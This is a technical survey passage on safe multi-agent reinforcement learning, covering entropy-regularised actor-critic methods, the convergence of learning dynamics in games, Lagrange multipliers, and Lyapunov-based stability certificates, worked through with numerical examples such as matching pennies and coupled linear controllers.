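These results support soft actor-critic with a cost limit more clearly than they support the tail-risk critic, because HASAC with an ordinary expected-cost limit also complied in all six tasks. The main measure was average cost, which doesn't show whether high-cost episodes became rarer. The tests also don't isolate the benefit of entropy, because soft actor-critic reuses old data while MACPO and MAPPO need fresh data for each round of updates. That difference alone could explain much of soft actor-critic's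 faster learning.

### WCMASAC without a shared reward

Parts of WCMASAC carry over to agents with individual rewards. Each agent can have its own soft critic, which still has a well-defined correct value for fixed policies. The equilibrium formula still describes the form of a solution, with Qᵢ in place of Q. The cost critics don't involve the reward, so the risk assumption is no more or less plausible than before.

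The argument for steady improvement fails when agents have individual objectives, because one agent's update could then lower another's return, as with Li and Azizan's method. At the merge, if the temperature is low, both drivers start by yielding and driver 1 updates first, driver 1's reward rises from 3 to nearly 4, while driver 2's falls from 3 to nearly 0. The proof of convergence depends on steady improvement, so it fails too.

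Potential games are an exception if every agent adds the entropy of all the agents to its own return, as in the joint objective, and subtracts the same penalties for cost. Because these terms are identical for all agents, the original potential plus the total entropy bonus minus the penalties is a potential for the new game, and it rises whenever one agent improves its own objective. If each agent adds only its own entropy, the argument still holds in one-shot games but can fail when an agent's actions affect how random the others will be later. Even when it holds, the argument covers only fixed multipliers. The agents must still find multipliers whose resulting policies satisfy the constraints, and because of the duality gap, such multipliers may not exist or may not lead to the best safe policy.

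## Whether the learning settles down

Learning is stable if the agents' policies converge during training instead of cycling or wandering. Write πₖ for the joint policy after k updates. In the strictest sense, the latest policy πₖ has to approach one fixed joint policy, which theorists call last-iterate convergence. Many theorems establish less. Some show only that the average of π₁, …, πₖ approaches an equilibrium, which can happen while the policies keep moving. Others bound each agent's regret,

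max over πᵢ of (1/K) Σₖ [Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ,ₖ) − Jᵢ(πₖ)],

which compares the agent's average return over K updates with that of the best single policy it could have used throughout.

A designer who stops training and deploys the latest policies needs last-iterate convergence. Low regret and a good average are weak evidence of how those policies behave or whether they satisfy a constraint.

### Matching pennies

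In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher earns 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent earns the opposite. At the only Nash equilibrium, both play heads half the time. But if the matcher leans towards heads, the opponent gains by switching to tails. The matcher then gains by switching to tails too, then the opponent by switching back to heads, and so on.

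Let u and v be the amounts by which the matcher's and the opponent's probabilities of heads exceed one half. The matcher's expected reward is 4uv, so its gradient is 4v, and the opponent's gradient is −4u. The combined gradient (4v, −4u) is always perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium. Infinitely small gradient steps therefore move the players in a circle around the equilibrium, while steps of size η multiply their squared distance from it by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.01, the distance doubles in about 870 updates. In a potential game, the players' individual gradients would instead lead uphill on a single function.

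An entropy bonus can stop the cycling, but it doesn't always do so. Write T for the temperature, since α is the learning rate in this literature. Heads is worth 4v more to the matcher than tails, so its soft best response is to play heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4v/T)), which is close to ½ + v/T when v is small. The opponent's is close to ½ − u/T. If both players jump to their soft best response at every update, then

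(u, v) → (v/T, −u/T).

Each jump turns the pair through a quarter circle and multiplies small deviations by 1/T. Play therefore settles if T is above 1 and moves away from the equilibrium if T is below 1. The table gives each player's chance of heads, with the matcher first:

| Update | T = 2 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0%, 51.0% | 51.0%, 51.0% |
| 1 | 50.5%, 49.5% | 52.0%, 48.0% |
| 2 | 49.8%, 49.8% | 46.0%, 46.0% |
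| 3 | 49.9%, 50.1% | 42.1%, 57.9% |
| 4 | 50.1%, 50.1% | 65.3%, 65.3% |
| 8 | 50.0%, 50.0% | 97.5%, 97.5% |

At T = 0.5, the players end up in a four-update cycle. Each plays heads about 98 per cent of the time for two updates, then about 2 per cent for the next two. Over a full cycle, each player's average policy is exactly the Nash equilibrium and its regret is zero. But if training stops during the cycle and the current policy is deployed, an opponent could exploit it for 0.96 per round.

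### Smaller steps

In smooth Q-learning, each agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, moves it a fraction α of the way towards the latest expected reward, and chooses actions with exponential weights at temperature T. The jump above is the case α = 1. For smaller α, small deviations in matching pennies follow

(u, v) → ((1 − α)u + αv/T, (1 − α)v − αu/T),

and they shrink if α < 2T²/(1 + T²). At T = 0.5 the learning rate must be below 0.4, and at T = 0.1 it must be below about 0.02. The players can therefore settle at any positive temperature if they learn slowly enough. At T = 0.1, even the best learning rate needs about 140 updates to halve a deviation, and at T = 0.01 it needs about 14,000.

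In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) proved convergence in the limit of infinitely small steps. Each agent in a network plays a two-player game with each neighbour, using the same policy against all of them. The agents' rewards, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight for that agent, always add up to zero. If every agent has a positive temperature, the policies converge exponentially fast to a unique quantal response equilibrium from any starting point at which every action has positive probability.

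The proof uses a Lyapunov function, applied here to the learning process and not to a controlled system. Let p be the equilibrium, x the current policies and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With weights wᵢ,

d/dt Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ xᵢ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ Tᵢ [KL(pᵢ ‖ xᵢ) + KL(xᵢ ‖ pᵢ)].

The rewards don't appear on the right-hand side because their contributions cancel in a zero-sum game. They only move the policies around the equilibrium. The entropy terms move the policies toward it, and this effect disappears if all the temperatures are zero.

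In simulations of an asymmetric version of matching pennies, play cycled around the equilibrium when neither player explored, and exploration by one player stopped the cycling. Exploration by a few agents was not enough in a chain of seven, where each agent tried to match the next and differ from the previous one. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, and over 100 runs without exploration, the even-numbered agents finished with a different policy each time. When only the first three agents explored, agents 4 and 6 still had no consistent outcome. When all seven explored, every run ended at the same equilibrium. Slowly lowering the exploration temperatures from there would lead the agents to one particular approximate Nash equilibrium.

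These are one-shot games, and the agents know the expected reward of each action. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends last-iterate convergence to games with states and a fixed number of steps H. Each agent makes an "optimistic" update, responding to a forecast of what the others will do next. To reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, N agents with A actions apiece use a step size of 1/(16N²H), which is 1/16,000 for ten agents and ten steps, and a temperature of ε/(2H log A). The algorithm takes the rewards and transition rules as inputs, so it isn't model-free.

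### Many players whose interests partly conflict

Outside zero-sum and potential games, learning often fails to settle. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) recounts two discouraging findings. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that chaotic learning becomes more common as the number of players grows. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) found that enough exploration makes smooth Q-learning converge in any game, but the amount their condition requires also grows with the number of players.

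Both results let every agent affect every other. In a network game, an agent's reward depends only on its neighbours, and Hussain and colleagues show that the number of neighbours can then matter more than the total number of agents. Smooth Q-learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent i satisfies

Tᵢ > δᵢ × (number of i's neighbours),

where δᵢ is the most that one neighbour's switch of action can change the reward of any of i's actions. A second condition replaces δᵢ with a measure of how far neighbours' interests coincide. It is zero if every pair plays a zero-sum game, so any positive temperature is then enough.

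If every pair of neighbours plays the same game, a tighter condition uses the spectral norm of the network, a measure of its overall connectedness. Suppose 101 agents each earn 1 for every neighbour they match and lose 1 for every neighbour they don't:

| Network | Spectral norm | Sufficient temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 2 | above 4 |
| Star, one agent linked to all others | 10 | above 20 |
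| Everyone linked to everyone | 100 | above 200 |

The figure for the ring would be the same with a million agents. A direct calculation for this game shows that half of each temperature is enough, so the conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary.

At these temperatures, however, the only equilibrium is for every agent to choose at random and earn nothing. On the ring, each agent could earn 2 if all chose the same action. At lower temperatures the agents can coordinate, but there are several equilibria, and the starting point determines which one they reach.

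Exploration also moves the agents away from Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues show that a quantal response equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε = max over i of Tᵢ [max over a of log πᵢ(a) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a)].

For the two drivers at the merge, this formula gives exactly what a driver would gain by always pushing, which is the 0.27 found earlier at a temperature of 1. A neighbour's switch changes a driver's reward by 3, so the condition with δᵢ requires a temperature above 3. At a temperature of 3, each driver pushes only 58 per cent of the time and could gain 0.42 by always pushing. But the drivers would settle at any positive temperature, because pushing is always worth exactly 1 more than not pushing. To limit the gain from deviating, Hussain and colleagues propose that a central coordinator choose the temperatures while the agents learn independently. In their simulations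 of large networks, this brought the agents closer to Nash equilibrium without making learning unstable.

One can also study typical games by drawing the rewards at random. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, vary the correlation between neighbours' rewards from −1, which is zero-sum, to 0. The further a game is from zero-sum, the more the agents need to explore for learning to settle down. The amount of exploration needed again depends on the number of neighbours but not on the total number of agents. Their formula is exact only for infinitely many actions and assumes that all agents have the same number of neighbours, but simulations of finite games agreed with it.

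*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2025) covers games in which every player affects every other, and extends the range to fully aligned rewards. The temperature needed for a unique outcome rises with the number of players and with the alignment of their rewards. With many players, it is roughly twice as high for identical rewards as for zero-sum ones. Below that temperature, players with aligned rewards converge to one of several equilibria, those with unrelated rewards occasionally cycle, and those with opposed rewards behave chaotically.

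Chaos in zero-sum games is consistent with the theorem of Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, which covers only games in which each agent's reward is a sum of rewards from separate two-player games. Without that requirement, the zero-sum condition barely restricts games with more than two players, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if one adds a third player who has no choices and receives minus the total of the other two rewards.

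### What is hard to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even in one-shot games. The problem is PPAD-complete, which puts it among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) point out that in discounted Markov games with individual rewards, even stationary correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are intractable to compute.

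Yorulmaz and colleagues extend this to policies that change over time. They show that if PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, then for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute coarse correlated equilibria that are mixtures of a modest number of joint policies, when the allowed error shrinks as the game grows. Independent learners produce mixtures of this form during training.

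In a one-shot game, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium whenever every agent's regret vanishes. That argument doesn't carry over to games with states, because an agent using a different policy would have reached different states, and the other agents, which are also learning, would have acted differently there.

These results rule out an algorithm that is fast and accurate in every game, but fast learning may still be possible in zero-sum games, in potential games or at a particular road junction. They also apply to constrained games, since a game without constraints is a constrained game whose budgets are too large to matter. And they suggest why agents can't always converge quickly at a low temperature. A quantal response equilibrium at a low enough temperature is almost a Nash equilibrium, so a fast way to find one in every game would also be a fast way to find approximate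 Nash equilibria.

Garrido-Merchán lists a separate obstacle that comes from limited information rather than limited computing time. If each agent's updates ignore the other agents' rewards, impossibility results rule out guaranteed convergence to Nash equilibrium across all games.

Learning is still possible, but slow. Yorulmaz and colleagues give an algorithm for agents that see only their own feedback. After K episodes of H steps, the distance between the agents' average play and a coarse correlated equilibrium is at most proportional to K^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving this bound takes 2.5 times as many episodes if H = 1, but about 1,300 times as many if H = 10. The bound covers only average play, so the agents' latest policies may still be changing.

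### Agents that expect the worst

Another approach is to redesign the agents so that they converge whatever the rewards. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* and its successor by Zhang and Mazumdar do this with two agents that are averse to risk. Each agent imagines an adversary that replaces the other agent's policy π₋ᵢ with a worse one, p, but pays a penalty D for departing from π₋ᵢ. In a one-shot game, agent i maximises

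min over p of [E rᵢ(πᵢ, p) + D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ] − Tᵢ ν(πᵢ).

The higher the risk aversion τᵢ, the more freely the adversary can depart from π₋ᵢ. The function ν, weighted by Tᵢ, penalises policies that aren't random enough.

Each agent plays a zero-sum game against its own adversary, so the rewards cancel in the stability calculation, much as they do in zero-sum networks. The agents affect each other only through the penalty D. For two standard choices of D and ν, every one-shot game has a unique equilibrium if 16T₁T₂τ₁τ₂ > 1. For example, if both weights are 0.2, this condition holds when both agents have a risk aversion above 1.25.

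Games with states need a further condition, because errors in the value of later states feed back into earlier ones. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* requires

γ ≤ m / (m + 2L(√|A₁| + √|A₂|)),

where m measures how strongly the penalties stabilise the game and L is the steepest slope of D. The two are linked, since D must have a curvature of at least m. It therefore rises by at least m between opposite corners of the policy space, which are √2 apart, so L is at least m/√2. With two actions each, the discount factor can then never exceed 0.2, and a reward three steps away is worth less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. The method also solves a one-shot game exactly for every state at every update, and the paper reports no experiments.

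Zhang and Mazumdar replace the exact solver with an actor-critic algorithm that learns from samples. The actor takes larger steps than the critic, the reverse of usual, so that the policies stay close to the equilibrium of the current value estimates. With steadily shrinking steps, the latest policies converge. Zhang and Mazumdar describe this as the first such guarantee for stationary equilibria in discounted games that assumes no special structure. The discount factor must still be below some threshold, and the agents must keep visiting every state and trying every action.

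The theorem also doesn't cover the usual entropy bonus, which gives a unique equilibrium in a one-shot game but not the stronger form of stability that the proof needs. A logarithmic barrier, ν(π) = −Σₐ log π(a), provides that stability but makes the agent less safe. In the earlier example, where the unsafe action was worth 1 less than the safe one, an agent with an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 chose the unsafe action 0.0045 per cent of the time. Leaving risk aversion aside, an agent with a logarithmic barrier of the same weight would choose it 9 per cent of the time.

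The experiments suggest that mild risk aversion helps even where the theorem doesn't apply. In a grid world where two agents repeatedly cooperate or defect, ten risk-averse runs had much more consistent reward curves than ten risk-neutral ones, and MAPPO and MADDPG were also unsteady. In a chase with two pursuers and a fixed prey policy, the final reward was 36.7 ± 2.7 over five risk-averse runs, compared with 35.5 ± 4.9 for MAPPO and 30.2 ± 9.5 for MADDPG. Both pursuers were rewarded for every catch, so this task doesn't test conflicting interests. Steady rewards are also weak evidence of steady policies, because the curves are averages over 100 episodes. The matching-pennies players' average reward would be a flat line at zero even while their policies kept repeating the four-step cycle.

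### Multipliers as further learners

None of these convergence results includes safety constraints. Enforcing a constraint with a multiplier adds another learning process that works against the agent's, because policy updates raise the Lagrangian while multiplier updates lower it. This is why the delivery vehicle in the first section cycled between its two routes.

An entropy bonus can stop this cycle too. If the vehicle jumps to its soft best response at each price, each update multiplies small deviations of the price from its resting value by 1 − 300η/T, where η is the multiplier's step size and T is the temperature. With the earlier step size of 0.004, the price settles if the temperature is above 0.6. If the vehicle and the price both change gradually enough, they settle at any positive temperature.

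A second vehicle changes this. As before, the fast route costs each vehicle twice as much when both take it. Each vehicle has its own reward, its own budget of 10 and its own multiplier. The learning can settle only where both vehicles take the fast route on about 21 per cent of trips. Suppose vehicle 1 takes it slightly more often. This raises vehicle 2's cost per fast trip, so vehicle 2 takes the fast route less often. That lowers vehicle 1's cost per fast trip, so vehicle 1 takes the route even more often. Eventually vehicle 1 exceeds its budget and its multiplier rises, while vehicle 2's falls, until they swap roles.

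Whether this swing dies out depends on the temperature T. Near the resting point, a small difference between the vehicles' policies reinforces itself by a factor of about 0.82/T + 0.18. Below a temperature of about 1, this factor exceeds 1 and the vehicles never settle, no matter how small the steps are. Penalising each vehicle for both vehicles' costs, as in the potential games of Alatur and colleagues, does not help, because it raises the threshold to about 2.

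Learning without multipliers can avoid this kind of oscillation. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* adds the logarithm of each constraint's remaining slack to the potential, which keeps the agents strictly inside the limits. Training then reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium at some point within on the order of 1/ε³ updates, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without shared constraints. The final policy isn't guaranteed to be an ε-Nash equilibrium.

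No published theorem appears to establish last-iterate convergence for agents with entropy bonuses, individual rewards and individual constraints. WCMASAC includes entropy and individual costs, but its convergence argument relies on a common reward. The two-vehicle example shows that if each agent adjusts its own multiplier, such a theorem would in general need to assume more than a positive temperature and small steps, even with two agents and a single state.

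## Whether the controlled system stays stable

When training ends, the agents' policies stop changing, but the system they control keeps moving. Its state depends on their actions, and their actions depend on its state. Control engineers call this a closed loop, and they want to know whether the state stays near a target. Suppose that a system at its target remains there. Under fixed policies, the target is

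- stable if the state stays as close to it as anyone might require, provided it starts close enough;
- asymptotically stable if, in addition, a state that starts nearby approaches the target over time;
- exponentially stable if the distance to the target after t steps is at most Cηᵗ times the initial distance, for some constants C > 0 and η between 0 and 1.

Work on random policies often uses stability in mean cost instead. If c(s) measures how far state s is from the target, this means E[c(sₜ)] tends to zero as t grows. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) points out that this condition does not imply stability in the usual sense. The condition concerns only where trajectories end up, and in some nonlinear systems a trajectory that starts next to the target moves far away before it returns.

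A stable system can still be unsafe. Suppose a warehouse robot starts 8 metres from its charger and covers half the remaining distance at every step. The charger is an exponentially stable equilibrium, but if a forbidden zone is centred halfway along the route, the robot lands in the middle of it after one step. A robot that circles the warehouse forever while avoiding the zone is safe, but it never settles at the charger.

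### Two agents that are stable only alone

Suppose each of two agents controls a position xᵢ and wants to bring it to zero, but each position also pushes the other:

xᵢ′ = 1.2xᵢ + 0.5xⱼ + uᵢ, with uᵢ = −kxᵢ

The gain k determines how hard an agent pushes back. If the other agent stays at zero, each step multiplies an agent's position by 1.2 − k. If both move, each step multiplies equal positions by 1.7 − k and opposite positions (x₂ = −x₁) by 0.7 − k. Every other starting point is a sum of these two patterns.

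| Gain k | One agent alone | Equal positions | Opposite positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

At k = 0.5, each agent's error shrinks by 30 per cent per step when the agent is tested alone, but the errors grow by 20 per cent per step when the agents run together. A joint test could also fail to reveal this growth if it started from (1, −1), where each agent's push helps to cancel the other's error. At k = 0.9, the pair is stable from every starting point.

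### Lyapunov functions

This calculation is easy because the equations are linear and known. Lyapunov's method applies more widely. It requires a continuous function L that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If L(s′) ≤ L(s) at every step, the target is stable. If L falls strictly whenever the state is away from the target, the target is asymptotically stable. (*TRIDENT* applies similar conditions to cost budgets, which is a different use.)

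A candidate Lyapunov function for the two agents is L = x₁² + x₂². At k = 0.9, every step reduces L by at least 36 per cent. At k = 0.5, a step from (1, 1) raises L from 2 to 2.88. At k = 0.7, L never rises, but agents that start at (1, 1) stay there, so the target is stable but not asymptotically stable.

Zhang, Dong and Pan (2020) emphasise in *Lyapunov-Based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multi-agent Control* that a high return does not guarantee stability. Suppose one of the agents is alone, with a penalty of x² + 10u² per step and a discount factor of 0.5. Its optimal gain is only about 0.14, so its position grows by almost 6 per cent per step. Pushing harder would add more to the penalty now than it would remove later, because discounting shrinks future penalties faster than the growth in position increases them. With a discount factor of 0.95, an optimal policy could still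 allow growth of up to about 2.6 per cent per step.

### Random actions keep the state moving

Now suppose both agents follow maximum-entropy policies, which add independent noise of variance v to their actions. At k = 0.9, the pair no longer settles at zero. Let z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which measures the slower of the two patterns. Each step multiplies its variance by 0.64 and adds v, so the variance approaches v/0.36, or about 2.8v. The faster pattern contributes about 1.0v, so the average of L stays near 3.8v. Raising the gain reduces this average to a minimum of about 2.7v, at k = 1.2.

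Keeping entropy high therefore conflicts with stability. A common setting for soft actor-critic requires an average entropy of at least −1 for each control. For normally distributed noise, this means a variance of at least 0.008, so L can't average less than about 0.02 here. Under this requirement, the pair can stay in a small region around the target but can't be stable in mean cost. Removing the noise after training solves the problem for this linear system, because the noise doesn't affect the factors in the table. In a nonlinear system, the designer would have to check the policies again without the noise.

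### A Lyapunov term for a team

Zhang, Dong and Pan built a Lyapunov condition into a multi-agent soft actor-critic algorithm. The algorithm uses centralised training with decentralised execution, and the agents share one reward and one joint critic. An agent's local observations may include its neighbours' states.

To check whether a new policy is stable, one would need to know the states it leads to, but the agents have only data from older policies. The paper's main theorem gets around this by limiting how much difference a change of action can make. Suppose the old policy is stable and has a Lyapunov function L. It took joint action a in state s and reached s′, and the new policy would take action ã instead. The new policy is also stable if, for every state s,

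L(s′) + l_L l_f ‖ã − a‖ − L(s) ≤ 0.

l_f is the most the next state can move per unit change in action, and l_L is the most L can change per unit change in state. So the middle term is the largest rise in L that the new action could cause.

For the two agents, the starting gain is k = 0.9 and L is the distance from the target, √(x₁² + x₂²). Every step reduces this distance by at least 20 per cent, and both constants are 1. Changing the gain to k̃ changes the joint action by |k̃ − 0.9| times the distance, so any gain from 0.7 to 1.1 satisfies the theorem's condition. The pair is in fact stable for gains up to 1.7.

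The result depends heavily on the choice of L. If L is the squared distance to the target, the theorem does not cover any change of gain. Close to the target, the decrease in L shrinks with the square of the distance, while the middle term shrinks only in proportion to the distance. So however small the change of gain is, the inequality fails at some state near the target.

The theorem's assumptions are also far from the conditions of training:

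- The inequality must hold at every state. Zhang, Dong and Pan acknowledge that agents can't visit infinitely many states, and present the theorem as a potential way to use old samples.
- The dynamics must be deterministic and respond to actions at a bounded rate l_f. A model-free learner doesn't know that rate, so somebody has to supply or estimate it.
- The old policy must already be stable, but the algorithm starts from untrained networks.

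Even when the theorem applies, L may stay constant, so the agents are guaranteed to stay near the target but not guaranteed to reach it. A random policy also violates the inequality at the target, where L(s) = 0 and any movement makes the left-hand side positive.

In practice, a neural network learns L by predicting the total cost over a finite number of steps. The actors then minimise

α Σᵢ log πᵢ − Q + β ΔL

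averaged over the replay buffer, where ΔL is the left-hand side of the inequality plus β times the cost. The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm doesn't raise it when the agents violate the condition, as it would a multiplier. Because ΔL can be negative, a large fall in L at one stored state can also make up for a rise at another. The penalty encourages stability, but minimising it doesn't establish the inequality even at the states in the buffer.

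In the experiment, a rendezvous task, simulated vehicles started in different places and had to meet at a location that only some of them, the leaders, knew. Zhang, Dong and Pan trained the agents with and without the Lyapunov term and tested each version from 500 random starts. An episode counted as a success only if every agent ended up at the target. Training converged in both versions, but the success rate was much higher with the Lyapunov term. This is good evidence that the term helped, and that agents with similar-looking learning curves can behave differently. It's weaker evidence of stability, because training episodes lasted only 40 steps and the success rate doesn't measure whether the agents would have stayed at the target.

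### One number from each controller

A joint critic needs data from every agent. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (Yao, Han and Yin, 2024) instead presents a distributed Lyapunov actor-critic, in which each controller has its own critic and observes only its own part of the system. Controller i's cost cᵢ is the squared distance between its local state sᵢ and a local reference state. The controllers exchange one number each per sample during training and nothing afterwards.

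Controller i sends the others

mᵢ = Lᵢ(sᵢ′) − Lᵢ(sᵢ) + κcᵢ

where κ is a positive constant and Lᵢ is the controller's estimate of its own future discounted cost. The sum of these numbers should be zero or less on average. In the two-agent example, take k = 0.9, κ = 0.3 and squared positions for both Lᵢ and cᵢ. From (0, 1), the agents move to (0.5, 0.3). Agent 1 sends 0.25, because agent 2 has pushed it away from its target, and agent 2 sends −0.61. The sum is −0.36, so the pair passes. If each agent's own Lᵢ had to fall, agent 1 would fail even though the pair is converging.

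If the critic is accurate, discounted future cost satisfies L(s) = c(s) + γL(s′). With the paper's settings of γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.5, the condition then requires the future cost L(s′) to be at most ten times the present cost c(s). If cost shrinks at a constant rate, it has to fall by at least about 5 per cent per step.

Yao, Han and Yin prove that the system is stable in mean cost if

E[L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −κ E[c(s)],

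where L is the sum of the local functions and the averages run over the states that the policies visit in the long run. They assume that these states have a single long-run distribution. But once the state follows that distribution, E[L(s′)] equals E[L(s)] under any policy, simply because the distribution no longer changes. The left-hand side is therefore zero, and the condition holds only if the average cost is zero, which is what the theorem sets out to prove.

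The algorithm has to check the condition on stored episodes, where the state may still be approaching its target, so the result can be misleading. Suppose the two agents start each episode at (1, 1) with k = 0.9 and noise of variance 0.01. With κ = 0.3, they meet the condition on average over 20-step episodes but fail it over 50-step episodes with the same policies. The 20-step episodes contain mostly the initial approach, while the 50-step episodes also include the later stage, when noise keeps the cost above zero.

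The actors must also meet the entropy floor of −1 per control, which conflicts with a mean cost of zero whenever their actions affect the state near the target. They have no other objective, and Yao, Han and Yin do not claim that the resulting policies are optimal.

The method was tested on a simulated chemical plant with two reactors and a separator. The plant turns a raw material into a useful product, some of which breaks down into a by-product. Each vessel had a controller that observed its temperature and two concentrations and set its heating. Over 100 random starts, the average state approached the reference within about an hour and stayed close to it. The average still moved towards the reference when the random disturbances were 100 times larger, though individual trajectories were noisier. When the reference changed during a run, the learned controllers overshot moderately but settled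 faster than model predictive control, which used the plant's equations.

These are strong results for controllers that don't communicate. However, the reference states came from simulations of the plant without feedback, which suggests that the plant would tend to settle at many of them anyway. The test therefore shows more about speed and accuracy than about stabilising an unstable system. The mean cost also could not have reached exactly zero, because the disturbances were persistent. Each controller has its own cost, but the stability condition applies to the total, so the controllers are working as a team.

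### What single-agent methods add

Single-agent work has explored other ways to obtain a Lyapunov function for soft actor-critic. *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) learns one from sequences of states, and *LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) calculates one from a fitted model. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou add separate safety constraints.

| Method | Certificate | Knowledge of the dynamics |
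|---|---|---|
| Barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic | Learned estimate of future cost | Approximate equations, corrected from data |
| MSACL | Neural network | None, but assumes no randomness |
| LC-SAC | Quadratic formula | Linear model fitted to an existing controller's data |

The **barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic** method requires the certificate to fall by a fixed fraction at each step and limits how fast the agent may approach a forbidden state. These requirements can conflict. Suppose a robot can move 0.7 metres per step and its charger is 6 metres away. Directly between them is a round forbidden zone with a radius of 1 metre, whose edge is 1 metre from the robot. If the robot must reduce its distance to the charger by 10 per cent and its distance to the zone by no more than 20 per cent, it has no valid move. A backup controller then takes over, treating safety as a strict constraint and stability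 as a goal, so that the robot can go round the zone. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou report fewer safety violations than with the baseline algorithms in two simulated tasks.

**MSACL** trains its certificate L on sequences of up to 20 steps. It labels a later state as good if the distance to the target has fallen enough since the first state. After 10 steps, for example, the distance must have fallen to about 63 per cent of its initial value. The network learns to make L fall sufficiently on good examples but not on bad ones, and the policy receives a bonus for making L fall quickly.

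Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on six tasks and tested the best policy from 100 starting states. On a pendulum, MSACL came within 0.01 of the target in 98 per cent of trials, compared with 74 per cent for plain soft actor-critic. When a quadcopter had to follow a moving reference, MSACL came within 0.01 in every trial, and no other algorithm ever did. It stayed that close for only about 620 of the roughly 950 remaining steps, but stayed within 0.05 almost throughout. The quadcopter needed training on longer sequences, because training on single steps never brought it within even 0.2. Zhang, Xing and colleagues state that the method lacks a formal guarantee of stability.

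In **LC-SAC**, Kushwaha and Biron first collect data with a conventional controller and fit a linear model to them, using extra coordinates to capture nonlinear behaviour. They then use standard control theory to derive a quadratic certificate from the model. During training, they use a multiplier to penalise policies when the model predicts that the certificate will rise. The penalty is based on the worst quarter of the cases in each batch.

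Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that the guarantee covers the fitted model, not the real system. They also claim asymptotic stability from the requirement that the certificate never rise, which isn't enough, as the two agents with k = 0.7 show. A more serious problem is that when the fitted model is unstable, they divide its state matrix by its largest growth factor, which was 1.31 for a pole balanced on a cart and 1.16 for a quadcopter in three dimensions. For the two agents, this would change the growth factors without control from 1.7 and 0.7 to 1 and 0.41. With k = 0.5, the altered model would predict that errors at least halve at every step, while the real errors could grow by 20 per cent.

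In tests with five training runs per task, LC-SAC had returns 8 to 15 per cent lower than plain soft actor-critic on all four quadcopter tasks and slightly higher on the two cart tasks. A variant that penalised the average violation raised the return on the cart by about a quarter. The clearest benefit was more consistent training there, as the standard deviation across runs fell from 52 to 1. Both versions had lower returns than plain soft actor-critic when the task was to stabilise a quadcopter, although the abstract describes them as matching or improving on it in stabilisation tasks.

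### When agents have different targets

None of these methods handles agents with incompatible objectives. Yao, Han and Yin give each vessel its own reference, but together the references form a single equilibrium of the whole plant.

Agents with different targets need to coordinate even when the targets are compatible. Suppose agent 1 in the linear example has a target of 1 and agent 2 a target of 0, and each corrects its distance from its own target with a gain of 0.9. The system is stable, but the agents settle at about 2.6 and 1.9. To stay at their targets, agent 1 must add a constant push of −0.2 and agent 2 a constant push of −0.5. Agent 2 therefore has to know, or learn, agent 1's target.

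If the targets are incompatible, no policy can bring every agent's cost to zero. Suppose two agents control the temperature of one room, and one has a target of 20 degrees and the other 24. If each changes the temperature by half the gap to its own target, the room settles at 22. That temperature is stable, but the system isn't stable in mean cost with respect to either agent's target. If each agent instead keeps increasing its heating or cooling until it reaches its target, both grow without limit while the room stays at 22.

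When agents have individual objectives, stability has to refer to the point where the system settles under their joint policies. This point may be unknown before training, and it moves as the agents learn. A Lyapunov function has to be zero there, so a certificate built around a fixed target would be wrong.

Agents that share a target may still disagree about who should do the work of stabilising the system. If the two agents in the linear example have different gains, and neither gain is so large that the agents overshoot, stability requires

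(k₁ − 0.2)(k₂ − 0.2) > 0.25.

This limit is similar to the one on the robots in the corridor. If the agents are penalised for pushing, each would rather the other push harder. Agent 1 can reduce its gain to 0.4 only if agent 2 raises its own above 1.45, and if agent 1's gain falls below about 0.33, no gain for agent 2 can stabilise the pair. A condition on the sum of the agents' Lyapunov functions could enforce the limit, but it would not determine how the agents divide the effort.

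## How centralised cooperative learning differs

Much of the work on safe multi-agent learning is both centralised and cooperative, which makes it easy to treat the two as one property. Training is centralised if the algorithm uses information from all the agents at once. It is cooperative if all the agents try to raise the same return. Any combination is possible:

| | Common reward | Individual rewards |
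|---|---|---|
| Centralised training | MACPO | MADDPG |
| Independent learning | IPPO | iProxCMPG |

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) trains one central reward critic for the whole team, while MADDPG trains a central critic for each agent's own reward. In IPPO, each agent runs ordinary proximal policy optimisation on its own data, even if all agents receive the same reward. Only MACPO and iProxCMPG include constraints. LiRA belongs with MADDPG because its coordinator trains agents that each have their own reward.

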